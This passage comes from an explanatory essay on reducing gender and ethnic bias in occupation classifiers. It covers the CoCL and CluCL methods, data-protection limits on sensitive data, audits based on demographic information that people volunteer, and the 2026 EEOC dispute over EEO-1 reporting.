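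CoCL falls between these cases. It gives nobody an ethnic label, and its penalty is an average over everyone in an occupation. But an engineer who uses it to reduce racial bias is relying on the information about ethnicity in name embeddings. CluCL is closer to labelling because it assigns each person to a cluster, and one of the clusters Romanov and colleagues found consisted mostly of Asian names. A cautious employer would assume that both methods need to meet the conditions of Article 4a when used to correct ethnic bias.

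Article 4a allows sensitive data only when other data is not enough. If names are not sensitive data, a regulator could argue that CoCL makes it unnecessary to ask people about their ethnicity. The best answer to this argument is that nobody can tell whether CoCL has reduced ethnic bias without reliable information about ethnicity. Romanov and colleagues had only inferred race labels, and they write that people should report their own race and gender because inferring them can be inaccurate and reductive.

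### Asking people and auditing the results

The main alternative is to ask applicants, or a sample of the people in the dataset, to volunteer their gender and ethnicity. The answers are kept from the classifier and used only to measure differences in its performance between groups. This avoids the errors in name statistics, which are worst for some of the groups most likely to face discrimination. It can also include non-binary people.

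An audit can work with answers from only some people. Suppose 200 female and 200 male surgeons respond, and the classifier correctly classifies 54.5 per cent of the women and 71 per cent of the men, as the bag-of-words classifier did on Bias in Bios. The gap of 16.5 points would have a margin of error of about 9 points, small enough to show that there is a problem. With 2,000 of each, the margin would be about 3 points. Rare occupations and combinations such as Black female surgeons are harder to audit, because there may never be enough people.

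People who state their gender may also differ from those who don't. If women who have experienced discrimination are less willing to state theirs, and their careers are less typical, the audit will miss some of the classifier's worst mistakes. An employer can reduce this problem by explaining what the data are for and not sharing the data with anyone who makes hiring decisions.

People have good reasons to hesitate, because records that reveal discrimination could also help someone discriminate, and a data leak could expose them. American officials also disagree about whether employers should have such data. In July 2026 the EEOC moved towards abolishing the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workforce. In *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, Morrissette (2026) urged readers to defend the report. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kalpana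 Kotagal argued that employers would still need demographic data for their own assessments and for state laws, and the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, responded by citing the Justice Department's opinion.

Demographic records can help either side in a lawsuit, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. Employers may worry that the records will give plaintiffs evidence, but they may also need them to defend themselves. If an employer doesn't collect the records, any disparity remains, and someone outside the company could still measure it, perhaps with much worse labels guessed from names.

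Attributes can influence a model's design even when they are kept out of the model. If an engineer audits two classifiers and keeps the one with the smaller gap, gender has influenced the choice, much as it does in a DLP. The influence is slight with two candidates, but an engineer who chooses among thousands is in effect training on the audit data, and the chosen classifier may have a small gap only by chance. Testing it on a second sample that wasn't used to make the choice would reveal this.

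For an employer without any demographic data, CoCL on scrubbed text is a reasonable supplement because it reduced accuracy only slightly on Bias in Bios, but it cannot replace an audit. If the employer can persuade even a few hundred people in its larger occupations to state their gender, it can test whether the penalty helps them and whether it harms women whose biographies resemble men's.
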